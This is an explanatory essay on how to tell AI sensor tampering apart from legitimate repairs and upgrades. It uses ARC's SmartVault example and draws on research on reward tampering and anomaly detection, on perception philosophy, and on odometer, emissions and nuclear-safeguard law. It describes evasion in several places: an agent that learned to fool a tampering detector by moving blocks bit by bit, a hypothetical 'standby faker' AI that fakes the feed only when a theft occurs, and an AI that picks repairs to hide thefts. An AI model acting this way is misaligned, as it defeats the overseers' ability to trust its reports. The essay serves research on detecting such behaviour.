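The proposal for decoupled approval starts from an impractical arrangement in which the AI describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting. Because the supervisor rates a tampering action before it happens, the action can't corrupt its own rating. Decoupled approval is meant to give the same protection without the wait.

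At each step the AI is in some situation *s* and has a policy π, which gives a probability for each available action. The training program draws two actions from this policy independently. The AI carries out the first, *a*. The supervisor rates the second, the query *k*, which may well be something the AI isn't doing. The program then adjusts the policy's parameters θ according to the rating of the query:

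θ ← θ + α · *d* · ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)

Here *d* is the rating as received, α sets the size of the adjustment, and the last term is the direction to move θ to make *k* more likely. This differs from ordinary training on approval only in that *k* and *a* are drawn separately.

An example with made-up numbers shows why this helps. The AI can either mend the vault's door, which the owner rates 1, or tamper with the meter that reports his ratings, which he rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the reported rating. Under ordinary training, mending earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the AI learns to tamper. Now suppose the two draws are separate and each is equally likely to pick either action.

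| The owner rates | Reported rating if the AI mends the door | Reported rating if the AI doctors the meter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mending the door | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Doctoring the meter | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Doctoring the meter inflates both rows equally, so mending still scores one point higher and training makes it more likely. More generally, if the reported rating is the true rating plus an offset that depends on what the AI did but not on the query, the offset's average effect on θ is its mean multiplied by the mean of ∇ log π(*k* | *s*). The second mean is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so a bonus shared by every action can't make all of them more likely.

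Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption about the offset is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the reported rating only for queries about the same action. Suppose the doctored meter adds 10 only when the owner is rating the doctoring. If the AI is equally likely to choose doctoring or mending, doctoring averages 5 and mending 1, so training favours doctoring. But if the AI doctors the meter in only one step out of twenty, doctoring averages 0.5 and mending still gets 1. The two averages are equal when the AI doctors the meter in one step out of ten. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that the protection may survive if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough to begin with, but they leave a rigorous treatment to later work.

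The team tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored value ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
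| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient is the method in the formula above, while Q-learning estimates a value for each action. The agent in the last row is a useful baseline because it had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident. Much of the improvement over ordinary rewards came from using approval at all. An agent that seeks only immediate approval has no reason to look for blocks, and those trained on approval of their own actions tampered mainly when they came across blocks on the way to the apples.

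The team also tried ordinary rewards with a penalty from a trained tampering detector. The agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. An owner who approves camera changes one by one could miss tampering in the same way, because each change seems too small to worry about.

Decoupled approval assumes that the supervisor's ratings are accurate and take long-term consequences into account. In the experiment, the ratings came from a neural network that the team had already trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor was unusually well informed. The owner who approved the narrow camera was less well informed, and his rating under this scheme would have been a mistake even though nobody had tampered with it. Uesato and colleagues add that decoupling may make rating harder, because supervisors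 have to judge what would follow from actions they never see.

### Odometers and engines

Legislators had to distinguish servicing from tampering long before AI systems were trained. Congress regulates odometers because, according to the U.S. Code's *Chapter 327—Odometers*, buyers rely heavily on the mileage to judge a car's condition and value, and are entitled to rely on it.

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, nobody may disconnect, reset or alter an odometer "intending to change the mileage registered". Repair is legal if the mileage reading stays the same. If it can't, the repairer must set the odometer to zero, and the owner or the owner's agent must attach a written notice to the left door frame with the earlier mileage and the repair date. Removing or altering that notice with intent to defraud is a separate offence.

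Resetting the odometer to zero makes the break in the record obvious, because few people will believe that a ten-year-old car has never been driven. A guess at the true mileage would often be closer but would look like an ordinary reading. After a camera upgrade, the vault's system could likewise start a new record, noting when the camera was changed and what the old one last showed, so that nobody mistakes the two for one continuous record.

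A repair can follow the servicing rule and still leave the odometer wrong. If an odometer stops for 20,000 miles and a mechanic then repairs it without changing the figure, the car still shows 20,000 miles too few. Under another provision, an owner who sells the car knowing the reading is wrong must state in writing that the actual mileage is unknown.

Under the Clean Air Act, whether a change to a vehicle's emission controls is legitimate depends on its purpose and result. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* forbids anyone from knowingly removing or disabling these controls after the vehicle is sold, but makes an exception for repairs. The exception covers work done to repair or replace the device, and temporary steps needed to repair something else, if the device is then put back. In both cases the device must work properly afterwards.

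A mechanic may take an off-road engine, such as a tractor's, out of its certified configuration during a repair if they restore it before it returns to service. EPA's *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control* (2026) corrects some manufacturers' belief that the tampering ban stopped them from helping outsiders with any repair that required temporarily disabling part of the emission controls. The regulations also allow changes in a temporary emergency if someone restores the engine as soon as possible.

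According to the letter, it also makes no difference what type of tool is used or whether the public can buy it. Under EPA's *Freedom to Fix*, manufacturers must also give independent repairers of cars and trucks the diagnostic data and reprogramming information they need. Much of this would presumably help someone disable the controls permanently. Under the law, therefore, the same tools, and even the same first steps, can be part of a repair or of tampering.

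EPA also suggests a safeguard that doesn't depend on trusting the mechanic. The manufacturer can make an override end automatically after the time the repair needs. If the fault is still there, the engine returns to its restricted state. A vault could treat an approved camera change the same way. The AI would have ten minutes to do the work, and then the system would go back to treating the camera as unreliable unless it passed a new test.

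The repaired camera easily passes the Clean Air Act's two tests. The narrow camera also passes both if its function is to film the diamond, but it fails the second if its function is to film the room, because it can't show the hatch. What counts as "proper functioning" therefore depends on how detailed the description of the function is, as does what counts as "the normal reason". For emission controls, a certificate removes this ambiguity by specifying the configuration in advance, and an owner could do the same for his camera.

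### Seals, cameras and gaps in the record

Nuclear inspectors have to account for what happens while a sensor is being changed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors can't watch every container constantly, so they measure the contents, seal the container and often point a camera at it. If the seal is unbroken and any footage has no gaps at the next visit, they can rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. A broken seal or failed camera doesn't prove that material was taken, but inspectors can no longer rely on the old measurement and generally have to measure again.

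This differs from a rule based only on whether the camera works now. After sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj in June 2021, Iran removed the IAEA's cameras there, and inspectors could install new ones only that December. Even if the new cameras worked perfectly, they could not show what had happened in the months between. Iran removed more cameras in 2022. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it.

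Measuring again can show whether uranium is still in a drum, but it works less well for questions about the past, such as how many centrifuges a workshop made while nobody was filming. Inspectors can count the machines they are shown, but not any kept elsewhere. They also need access. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, inspectors could not get to the enriched uranium they had previously verified, and the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about that uranium as well.

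### When the servicer can deceive the inspector

Each of these rules is weaker if the person who services the sensor is willing to lie about it, and purpose is the easiest thing to lie about. Courts can infer a mechanic's intentions from his messages or from what he charged, but the purpose of a camera upgrade is hard to determine when an AI found it by searching thousands of plans. The AI may have kept the plan for its effect on the score and only later come up with the reason it gives the owner.

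A functional test is better evidence, unless the equipment behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during it. The cars passed but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the rules allowed.

Disclosure works only if the notice is true. A dishonest repairer who can set an odometer to zero can also write 40,000 miles on the door-frame notice when the old reading was 140,000. A buyer would need an independent record, such as an old inspection certificate, to find out. The Clean Air Act lets officials examine manufacturers' records and carry out inspections, but if a manufacturer falsified its records consistently, officials could rely only on the inspections.

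This suggests that if an AI maintains the vault, the owner should keep the evidence of a sensor change where the AI can't alter it. The IAEA has long used metal seals with unique marks on the inside. Its staff photograph the marks before use, and after removing a seal they compare its marks with the photograph at their own headquarters, where the plant's operator can't interfere. The owner could likewise keep the old camera's last pictures and the approved specification on a machine that the AI can't write to. He could also hire someone else to test the new camera.

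The investor only needs a jeweller to grade whatever is on the pedestal after the changeover. The heir would also need a record of her stone's distinguishing marks from before the changeover.

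## Would a test other than normality do better?

ARC's criterion has trouble with repairs and upgrades because a newly repaired or replaced camera is no longer quite normal. A test that doesn't mention normality might avoid this problem. The owner could ask which part of the vault the AI changed, what the screen would have shown if the diamond had been missing, or why the AI made the change.

### Which part did the AI change?

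The crudest component test flags any plan that interferes with the camera, recorder or screen. It catches the faked feed and passes every novel defence that leaves the equipment alone. But it also flags the repaired camera and the approved upgrade, and it passes both swaps, because the thief touches only the diamond.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives a more careful definition. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns to take actions that earn a numerical reward. A program computes the reward from information about the world, and the AI can tamper with either the program or the information.

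The user hopes the program will reward the right thing as long as certain conditions hold, such as the AI not editing the source code. The AI tampers with the program if it influences the program by making one of these conditions fail. The information is useful because it is related to the features of the world that matter for the task. The AI tampers with the information if it changes this relationship beyond its "intended range of variation". A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows, but most users would expect that.

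The observation is *O* = *O*(*S*; Θ). For the vault, *S* would include whether the diamond is there, Θ would describe the state of the camera, and *O* would be the picture. Tampering means causing Θ to take a value outside the intended range. This definition sensibly excludes repairing a dead camera, because the repair brings Θ back into the range. It also excludes the approved upgrade if the owner's intended range includes the new camera.

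Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to find out when an AI has a reason to tamper. A square stands for a decision, a diamond shape for the reward and a circle for anything else. Solid arrows show what can affect what, and dotted arrows show what the AI knows when it decides. The AI can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the reward. In the vault example, one path runs from the AI's action through the actual diamond to the picture and the rating, and another runs through the camera. Without the path through the camera, the AI would have nothing to gain from touching it, but the path's existence doesn't guarantee that the AI has something to gain.

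But a repair affects the reward by the same path as a faked feed. In one of the team's examples, an agent in a grid of tiles earns rewards for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. It sees only four tiles at a time, and each visit to a certain tile sticks a picture of a diamond to part of its lens. Its best strategy is to cover its whole view with pictures and go to the goal area. If it tries to add a fifth picture, they all fall off and it can see again. All five visits affect the reward through the state of the lens. Only the intended range distinguishes the four that spoil the view from the fifth, which restores it, and somebody has to specify that range.

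Someone also has to decide what counts as part of the camera. Everitt and colleagues point out that a camera with a photograph in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, so its relationship to the world as a whole hasn't changed. They therefore define tampering in terms of the relationship between the camera's image and the task-relevant features, such as whether a diamond is there.

The swap for a fake is still ambiguous. Even before the swap, the vault's camera would have shown a diamond if a good imitation had been on the pedestal. If the imitation counts as part of the vault's state *S*, the camera responds to *S* as before, and the plan has produced a state that gets too high a rating. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and distinguish it from tampering. If the imitation counts as part of Θ, like the pictures on the lens, the plan is tampering. The verdict on the identical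 diamond again depends on what the owner values.

One of the team's remedies bases the reward on what the AI believes about the world instead of on the picture. An AI that has faked a picture knows that the diamond is gone, so it would gain nothing from the fake. However, the reward program would have to interpret the AI's beliefs correctly, which is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again. The AI also has no reason to keep track of the real diamond unless some possible future observation would reveal it. This condition holds in the grid of tiles, because the agent can clear its lens, but not for two stones that no sensor can tell apart.

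### A wrong reading or a changed world

A component test should report that the recorder is wrong when the feed is faked, but that the vault has changed after an ordinary theft. Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies*, try to distinguish these cases from data alone. They give each quantity *j* a true value *X\**ⱼ and a recorded value *X*ⱼ. Normally the true value is a function *f*ⱼ of its causes and random noise, and the recorded value equals the true one.

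In a mechanistic anomaly, something replaces the true value:

*X\**ⱼ = (1 − *Z*ⱼ) · *f*ⱼ(causes, noise) + *Z*ⱼ · *O*ⱼ(mech)

In a measurement anomaly, something replaces only the record:

*X*ⱼ = (1 − *W*ⱼ) · *X\**ⱼ + *W*ⱼ · *O*ⱼ(meas)

*Z*ⱼ and *W*ⱼ are switches that are almost always 0, and the two *O*ⱼ terms are the abnormal values that take over when a switch is 1. ("Mechanistic" here refers to the world's mechanisms. In ARC's "mechanistic anomaly detection" it refers to the predictor's.)

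The two kinds of anomaly affect other quantities differently. If the diamond leaves the vault, the weight on the pressure plate falls, whereas a camera failure alone leaves the weight unchanged. When the screen shows an empty pedestal but the plate still registers the usual weight, a single camera fault is the simplest explanation. Suhr and colleagues build this preference for few faults into their method, which searches for the smallest set of changes that makes the data likely.

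They tested the method on simulated networks of 15 quantities and on two real datasets. One came from Causal Chambers, laboratory devices with known causal structure. On that dataset, the method identified 90% of the true sources of medium-strength anomalies when it had the correct causal diagram. It did worse when it had to learn the diagram from the data, and every method they tried performed poorly on the weak anomalies in the other dataset. When it had found a source, it classified the type of anomaly more accurately than a simpler rule that checks whether quantities further down the causal chain look unusual.

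A study of New York taxi trips shows that the distinction between measurement and mechanistic anomalies leaves out authorisation. One trip had a recorded distance of 9.4 miles in 0.2 minutes, more than three times the speed of sound, and the method correctly classified it as a measurement anomaly. Of the three mechanistic anomalies that Suhr and colleagues report, two were rides at the fixed $52 fare for JFK airport, and the third was a $220 fare for less than a minute and no distance, which they consider possibly fraudulent. All three got the same label because something other than time and distance had set the fare. The city authorises the airport fare, but the method cannot represent that.

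Preferring explanations with few faults also causes a problem in the vault example. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and the AI fakes the picture but forgets the pressure plate. The screen shows the diamond, but the plate registers no weight. The true explanation requires both a theft and a false picture, while a broken plate would explain the readings with one fault. Because the method treats faults as independent, it would probably select the broken plate. Assuming independence is reasonable for accidents, but here the AI faked the picture because of the theft.

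Some cases leave no evidence. Suhr and colleagues show that if nothing further down the chain depends on a quantity, even unlimited data cannot distinguish a false record from a real change. With a camera and no plate, an empty pedestal on the screen could be either. Swapping the diamond for an identical one is a harder case still, because it replaces the true value with the same value. The swap is a mechanistic anomaly by the formula, since *Z* is 1, but no quantity in the data changes.

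The method also assumes that a recorded value has no effects of its own. In the SmartVault, the AI uses the camera footage to choose its actions, so a false picture of an open door could lead it to move a real bolt. Suhr and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover systems that act on their own readings.

### What would the screen have shown otherwise?

A false record can also be correct by luck. If the recorder plays last week's picture while the diamond is still on its pedestal, the screen shows what is in the vault. Comparing the picture with the vault would reveal nothing wrong, even though the picture would stay the same if the diamond were stolen.

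Philosophers have discussed the same problem for human perception. Applying their arguments to a security camera is only an analogy, and none of them proposed it as a test for AI. In *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961), Grice imagines a person who seems to see a clock on a shelf. There is a clock there, but an expert is producing the impression by stimulating the person's brain. If the impression stays the same when someone takes the clock away, the person wasn't seeing the clock. A person sees the clock only if it helps cause the impression.

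A person doesn't see everything that helps cause his visual impressions, since the causes include the sun and his own eyes. An earlier proposal was that a seen object affects only some of a person's impressions, whereas a change in the sun would affect all of them. Grice objects with a case in which several objects on a dark night are each lit by their own hidden torch. Each torch affects only the impression of the object it lights, but nobody sees the torches.

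His own solution is to specify the right kind of cause by example. An object is seen if it causes an impression in the way that a hand does when one looks at it in good light, "whatever that kind of way may be". He leaves the details to specialists. ARC's criterion has a similar form, but the clean training set supplies the examples and an algorithm fills in the details. In both cases, someone must still decide how similar a new case has to be to the examples.

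Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, argues that similarity to the usual process is the wrong requirement. He considers an artificial eye in which a small television camera sends signals through a computer to electrodes in the brain. A blind person with a good enough device of this kind would see, though it uses hardly any of the usual biology. Lewis thinks that stretching "the usual process" to include the device would be backwards, because we know which processes to include only by already knowing which ones let a person see.

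*On the Capacity for Vision Through Sensory Substitution* (Pence, 2018) discusses devices that turn images into touch or sound. Experienced users can tell objects apart and jerk back from a surface that seems to be approaching.

A test that accepted any causal link between a scene and a matching experience would count too many cases as seeing. Lewis imagines a blind man with electrodes that, when switched on, always produce the experience of one landscape. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough. By chance, he is facing a landscape that matches the experience. The scene causes the experience, but he doesn't see the scene. He has a veridical hallucination, meaning one that happens to be true.

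The difference lies in what would have happened with another scene. Lewis requires a large class of possible scenes, divided into many groups. Any scene in the class would have to produce an experience that closely matches it, and scenes from different groups would have to produce different experiences. The size of the class, the number of groups and the closeness of the match are matters of degree, so he expects borderline cases.

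Whether a process counts as seeing doesn't depend on how often it works. If an artificial eye has a loose wire that makes contact only once, its owner sees at that moment. Lucky hallucinations don't count as seeing, however many occur in a row. This challenges the ε rule, which flags rare causes, because a repair that happens once in a million days can still give the owner a good view of his diamond.

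In the vault example, the test is whether the screen would have looked different if the pedestal had been empty. It gives the result most people would want in all four cases. The faked feed fails because the screen would have looked the same. The repaired camera passes, whoever repaired it, and so does the approved upgrade, which the owner can accept without a new clean training set. The novel defence passes because the method of defence doesn't affect what the camera would show if the defence failed.

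It can also identify what an upgrade loses. The old camera separated scenes with a robot arm at the hatch from scenes without one, while the narrow camera puts them in the same group. Comparing the groups would have shown the owner this loss before he approved the change.

Swapping the diamond for a fake is a more serious problem for this test. The camera still works, and it would show an empty pedestal if the pedestal were empty. It shows the fake as a diamond because it couldn't tell the two apart even before the theft, so it passes the test and the swap goes unflagged. The owner could add good imitations to the list of scenes that the camera must distinguish, but then the camera would fail even on an ordinary day when nobody has come near the vault, and the test would flag every picture it takes.

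ARC's criterion does better here because it depends on what caused this particular picture, so it can flag the swap even if the fake and the diamond look the same on camera. Under the rival test, the owner's best remedy is to buy a sensor that can distinguish glass from diamond.

A camera's picture can also match a room reliably without depending on it. Lewis describes a man whose hallucinations a computer can predict a few seconds ahead. The computer arranges lights on a screen in front of him to match each hallucination, so his experience always agrees with what is there. He still doesn't see, because his brain causes both the hallucinations and, through the computer, the lights. An AI could similarly play a video it made in advance and move the objects in the vault to match. Even years of agreement between screen and vault wouldn't show that the picture depends on the vault. To test that,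 someone would have to change the vault without the AI's involvement, as the owner does when he puts a random number on the pedestal.

### The standby faker

In one case that Lewis calls hard, a man's eye works perfectly, and the scene in front of him causes a matching experience in the ordinary way. But a censor stands by to make sure that he has exactly this experience. The censor does nothing because the scene happens to produce it. If the scene had been any different, the censor would have produced the same experience.

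Lewis concludes that the man doesn't see. The man can't tell one scene from another, so the match is a lucky accident. The censor never does anything, but this doesn't show that the man sees. The eye would respond to a different scene if the censor stayed idle, but he stays idle only because the scene is right, and we can't assume he would stay idle for a different one.

Two years later, Le Catt (1982) replied in *Censored Vision* that this is a clear case of seeing, and proposed that the experience can depend on the scene in steps. A different scene would have produced a different signal in the eye. If the signal alone had been different, after the censor had already checked the scene and stood down, the experience would have been different too. These two steps connect the scene to the experience, even though changing the scene would have left the experience the same.

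Bruce Le Catt was Lewis's cat, as Retraction Watch's *After 35 years, philosophy journal corrects article…by a cat* reports. The argument is still worth answering, because the vault has a matching case.

In the *standby faker* case, the diamond is on its pedestal, the camera is working and the screen shows the live picture. The AI has also written a program that checks the pressure plate before each frame and sends an old picture to the recorder only if the diamond is gone. No thief comes tonight, so the program never sends anything.

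The picture on the screen is true, and light from the diamond produced it, so ARC's criterion could reasonably pass it. The stepwise test also passes it, because if the camera's signal had changed just after the program's check, the screen would have shown the change. But the screen would have looked the same if the diamond had gone.

These verdicts are about different questions. The camera is filming the diamond, but the owner can't use the screen to find out whether the diamond is there. Suppose a thief succeeds on one night in a thousand. Without the standby faker, if the camera misses one theft in a hundred, seeing the diamond in the morning lowers the chance that it has gone to about one in 100,000. With the standby faker, the chance is still one in a thousand. This is a good reason for an owner who relies on the screen to flag the standby faker. He would have to give up only that program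 and could keep the AI's defences.

However, this verdict doesn't quite follow from Lewis's general definition. His censor blocks every alternative scene, while the standby faker blocks only scenes without the diamond. The screen would still show the owner cleaning the stone, a technician at the door or a chip in one facet. The faker is closer to Lewis's example of a hypnotised man who sees a black cat whenever there is a Martian in front of him. Lewis says that this man sees perfectly well when there are no Martians. A camera that fails only when there is a theft would also pass Lewis's test, because it responds correctly to a large class of other scenes. The owner therefore needs a test that specifies the scenes he cares about.

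ARC could also catch the standby faker by checking more than one forecast. If the predictor considers a thousand possible nights and a thief succeeds on one of them, the program fakes the picture on that night, and the normal reason no longer explains the picture. Someone who checks only the most likely night will miss this. Even on a quiet night, an explanation of the picture might include the fact that no program was waiting to replace it. The standby faker would then be abnormal at that level of detail.

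A later paper, *Perception as Controlled Hallucination*, argues that the causal theory should depend on what actually produces an experience, not on what would have made a difference to it. On that view the standby faker seems harmless, because the diamond produced the picture. But the same rule could count ordinary video compression as tampering. Many recorders store a complete frame only occasionally and store just the changes in between. The image of the diamond at 7:06 may be copied from 7:05, with no contribution from light that left the stone in the meantime. The recording is still good evidence, because the recorder would have stored a change if the diamond had moved.

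Le Catt's solution also has borderline cases. It works when the censor is separate from the eye, but Le Catt concedes that there is no clear verdict when the censor is part of the mechanism. The standby faker could be one line in the software that records every frame. Whether that line is a separate program or part of a slightly unusual recorder depends on how finely we describe the software.

The standby faker is also hard to find by experiment. *De Facto Dependence* (2002) compares cases like the censor with dispositions that disappear when anyone tests them. One example is an imaginary colour that destroys a viewer's brain before the viewer can experience it. Similarly, the vault's camera is disposed to show an empty pedestal if the pedestal is empty, but emptying it removes that disposition. An owner who removes the diamond himself can still catch a simple faker, because the screen shows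 the diamond on the pedestal while he holds it in his hand. A more sophisticated faker could check who took the diamond and fake the picture only for thieves.

### What was the change for?

The law on odometers depends partly on whether somebody intended to change the mileage, and one could judge the AI's changes to a camera in the same way. A planner that finds its plans by search doesn't record its intentions, so this test needs a definition of intention that doesn't rely on the planner's own account. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good, had that other action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome.

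In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knew he would.

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. The full definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes *Y*, and for the circumstances in which the agent meant to bring them about. Write π for what the agent did and π′ for an alternative. The set contains the agent's reasons if

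expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with *Y* fixed as it would be under π

and no smaller set (or narrower range of circumstances) would do. This last condition keeps out side effects that happen to accompany the real reasons.

Suppose an AI repairs the camera only to raise its score. It gets 1 point if the screen shows the diamond. Another AI gets 1 point only if the owner has a live view of the vault. Each loses 0.1 for the effort of a repair, so both score 0.9 if they repair the camera. The table gives their scores if they leave it alone.

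| What somebody guarantees | AI that wants a good picture | AI that wants the owner to have a live view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The camera will work again | 1 | 1 |
| An old picture of the diamond will appear on the screen | 1 | 0 |

Both AIs intended the camera to work, because neither would repair it if it were going to work anyway. They differ in the last row. An old picture would satisfy the first AI, so the picture was its goal, but the second AI would still repair the camera.

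If the criterion flags changes that an AI makes for the sake of the picture, it flags the first AI's repair and passes the second's, although the two cameras now work equally well. The flag helps predict what the first AI will do next. If the penalty for sending an old picture to the recorder were only 0.05, the AI would score 0.95 by sending one, and would do that instead of the repair. But this gives the owner no reason to undo a good repair.

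The same criterion would flag nearly everything the SmartVault does, because its planner selects plans by how good the picture looks. If a good picture were guaranteed, doing nothing would score as well as stopping a thief. So the novel defence, like the faked feed, is for the sake of the picture.

One reply is to look at the means the AI intended as well as its final goal. The definition covers means, because an agent also intends the steps it needs to reach its goal. A coffee-fetching robot intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if somebody else supplied them. In the novel defence, the planner intends the diamond to be safe as a way of getting a good picture, but in the faked feed it doesn't.

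But the criterion can't simply require that the AI intended to keep the diamond safe. In the repaired camera case, the diamond is safe whether or not the AI does anything. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome it believes it can't affect, so every ordinary repair would fail this requirement. For repairs, the list of acceptable means would have to include "the camera works", which brings back the question of what counts as working.

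A test of purpose is more useful for choices that look innocent from outside, such as the switch to the narrow camera. Suppose the old camera were guaranteed to hide the hatch too. If the AI would then have had no reason to switch, it chose the new camera to hide the hatch. If it would still have preferred the new camera for its sharpness, the blind spot was a side effect.

The definition also helps with the AI that repairs five of ten cameras, all in rooms that still have their diamonds. Each repair is sound, so each screen would show an empty pedestal if its diamond were gone. If the AI would have rated five cameras chosen at random just as highly, provided that no empty pedestal appeared on a screen, it was choosing cameras to hide the thefts. An AI that simply repaired the five nearest cameras would have rated a random choice lower, because it would mean more travel.

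However, this test allows harmful side effects. An AI that wants a sharper picture and knows that the new camera will hide the hatch, but doesn't care, is in the same position as Bob with Alice's car. Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent, and they note that a broader notion, indirect intent, includes side effects that are almost certain. An owner would probably want the broader notion for blind spots. But any upgrade has some almost certain side effects, so the owner would then have to say which ones matter.

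A test of purpose also helps little with the two swaps, because a thief carries them out and his reasons are not the AI's. If the AI merely failed to notice him, it had no purpose that would fail the test, even though the heir has lost her diamond.

Ward and colleagues suggest finding out an AI's purposes in practice by holding an outcome fixed and watching whether the AI changes what it does. They prove that this test gives the same answer as the definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent chooses the best action however the situation changes, and switches actions only when the new one is strictly better.

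Ward and colleagues apply the method to an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end. When researchers put it directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end anyway, so it had not been running there for the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course. A strict test would have to check every combination of outcomes that might have mattered to the agent, which Ward and colleagues say is infeasible.

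Telling a language model that an outcome is already certain can change more than the outcome. GPT-4 first told a user who might be having a heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin. That fits the idea that it had been trying to get him an ambulance. But the method gave a misleading result when a user asked for a translation of French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the method implies that GPT-4 had wanted him to learn how to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence made it notice what the text was about.

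If an owner tells his AI that the screen will show the diamond whatever happens, the result may be similarly misleading, because the AI may realise that he is testing it. With the vault's planner, he can avoid this by changing the predictor's forecast instead, so that the picture shows the diamond under every plan, and then running the search again. If the repair disappears from the best plan, the picture was the reason for it, unless the search breaks ties between plans at random, in which case the repair might have disappeared anyway.

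## Can one level of detail get every case right?

The rival tests still require the owner to specify something, such as a camera's intended range or the scenes it must tell apart. He could instead keep ARC's criterion and look for the level of detail that results in the fewest mistakes. The table applies the four explanations of the picture at 7:06 to the six test cases. A case passes if the explanation is true in that case and is flagged if the explanation is false.

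| Test case | Verdict most people want | A diamond is there | The camera films a diamond that is there | The camera films the same diamond | These atoms were never disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked feed | flag | flags | flags | flags | flags |
| Swap for a fake | flag | flags | flags | flags | flags |
| Swap for an identical diamond | depends on the owner | passes | passes | flags | flags |
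| Repaired camera | pass | passes | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Approved upgrade | pass | passes | disputed | disputed | disputed |
| Novel defence | pass | passes | passes | passes | disputed |

Four of the rows need some explanation.

- In the *swap for an identical diamond*, the investor agrees with both passes and the heir with both flags.
- The *repaired camera* passes all three finer levels if "the camera" means any camera in working order. It fails them if the phrase means a camera in exactly the state the technician left it in.
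- The *approved upgrade* needs an even broader reading, because "a working camera of this model" covers the repair but not the new camera.
- The *novel defence* passes the finest level if the AI stops the thief at the door. It fails if he has already lifted the diamond off its pedestal when the AI stops him.

The coarsest level does best in the table, with five cases right and the sixth right for the investor. But it would also pass an old recording that plays while the diamond happens to be safe, and nobody knows how to apply it. Applying it would require finding the part of the predictor's calculation that represents whether a diamond is there. Anyone who could find that part could read the answer from it, and would already have solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

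If "the camera" means any working camera, the explanation "the camera films a diamond that is there" gets every case right for the investor, and "the camera films the same diamond" gets every case right for the heir. Each of these two owners therefore has a level of detail that works, though no single level works for every owner. But an algorithm finds the explanation, and nothing in the clean training set would lead it to describe the camera broadly and the heir's diamond narrowly.

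### Clever defences and unfamiliar drills

The novel defence does well in the table because all four explanations go back no further than the diamond. A longer explanation would include the reason nobody disturbed it. In the appendix to the Alignment Research Center's post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano lists three ways the diamond can look safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops him, or somebody steals it and tampers with the sensors.

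Christiano expects the criterion to distinguish the defence from tampering, but it may also distinguish the defence from a day with no robbery attempt. If the clean training set contains no robbery attempts, stopping a robber is as new as tampering, and the criterion may treat both as equally suspicious. This can happen even if the predictor models the defence accurately.

He thinks the approach is worth pursuing anyway. An AI under this restriction could still carry out plans that no person understands, as long as the picture of the diamond comes about in the usual way. For some other uses, such as catching an AI that behaves well only until it can safely misbehave, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for human supervision. But his main hope is to repair the criterion.

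In a comment on the Alignment Research Center's post, Vaniver objected that important cases typically involve doing things for unusual reasons. Someone who asks an AI for a safe cancer cure can't require the drug to work for the normal reason, because no earlier drug has cured that cancer.

The former ARC researcher continues the critique in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* with a more exotic robbery. The thief's nanobots, microscopic robots that never appeared in the training cases, seize the diamond. The AI builds its own nanobots and shoots the thief's down, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The researcher finds it hard to believe that any boundary would class this defence as normal and tampering as abnormal.

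Other researchers at ARC agreed that cases like this would probably cause false alarms, but they disagreed with the critic about how strange a case would have to be. The critic expected false alarms whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drilling machine, while colleagues expected them only in more outlandish situations. The critic adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful, since nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms one could count.

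The drill and the nanobots would trigger the criterion in different ways. The nanobots move the diamond, so the finest level in the table flags them. The drill never touches the diamond, and if the AI stops the thief in time, none of the four levels flags the drill. It would cause a false alarm only if the explanation included how the vault usually stops thieves. In effect, the critic is pessimistic because they expect explanations to trace causes a long way back. ARC's post gives some reason to expect this, because it treats "nobody came" and "the AI stopped him" as separate reasons.

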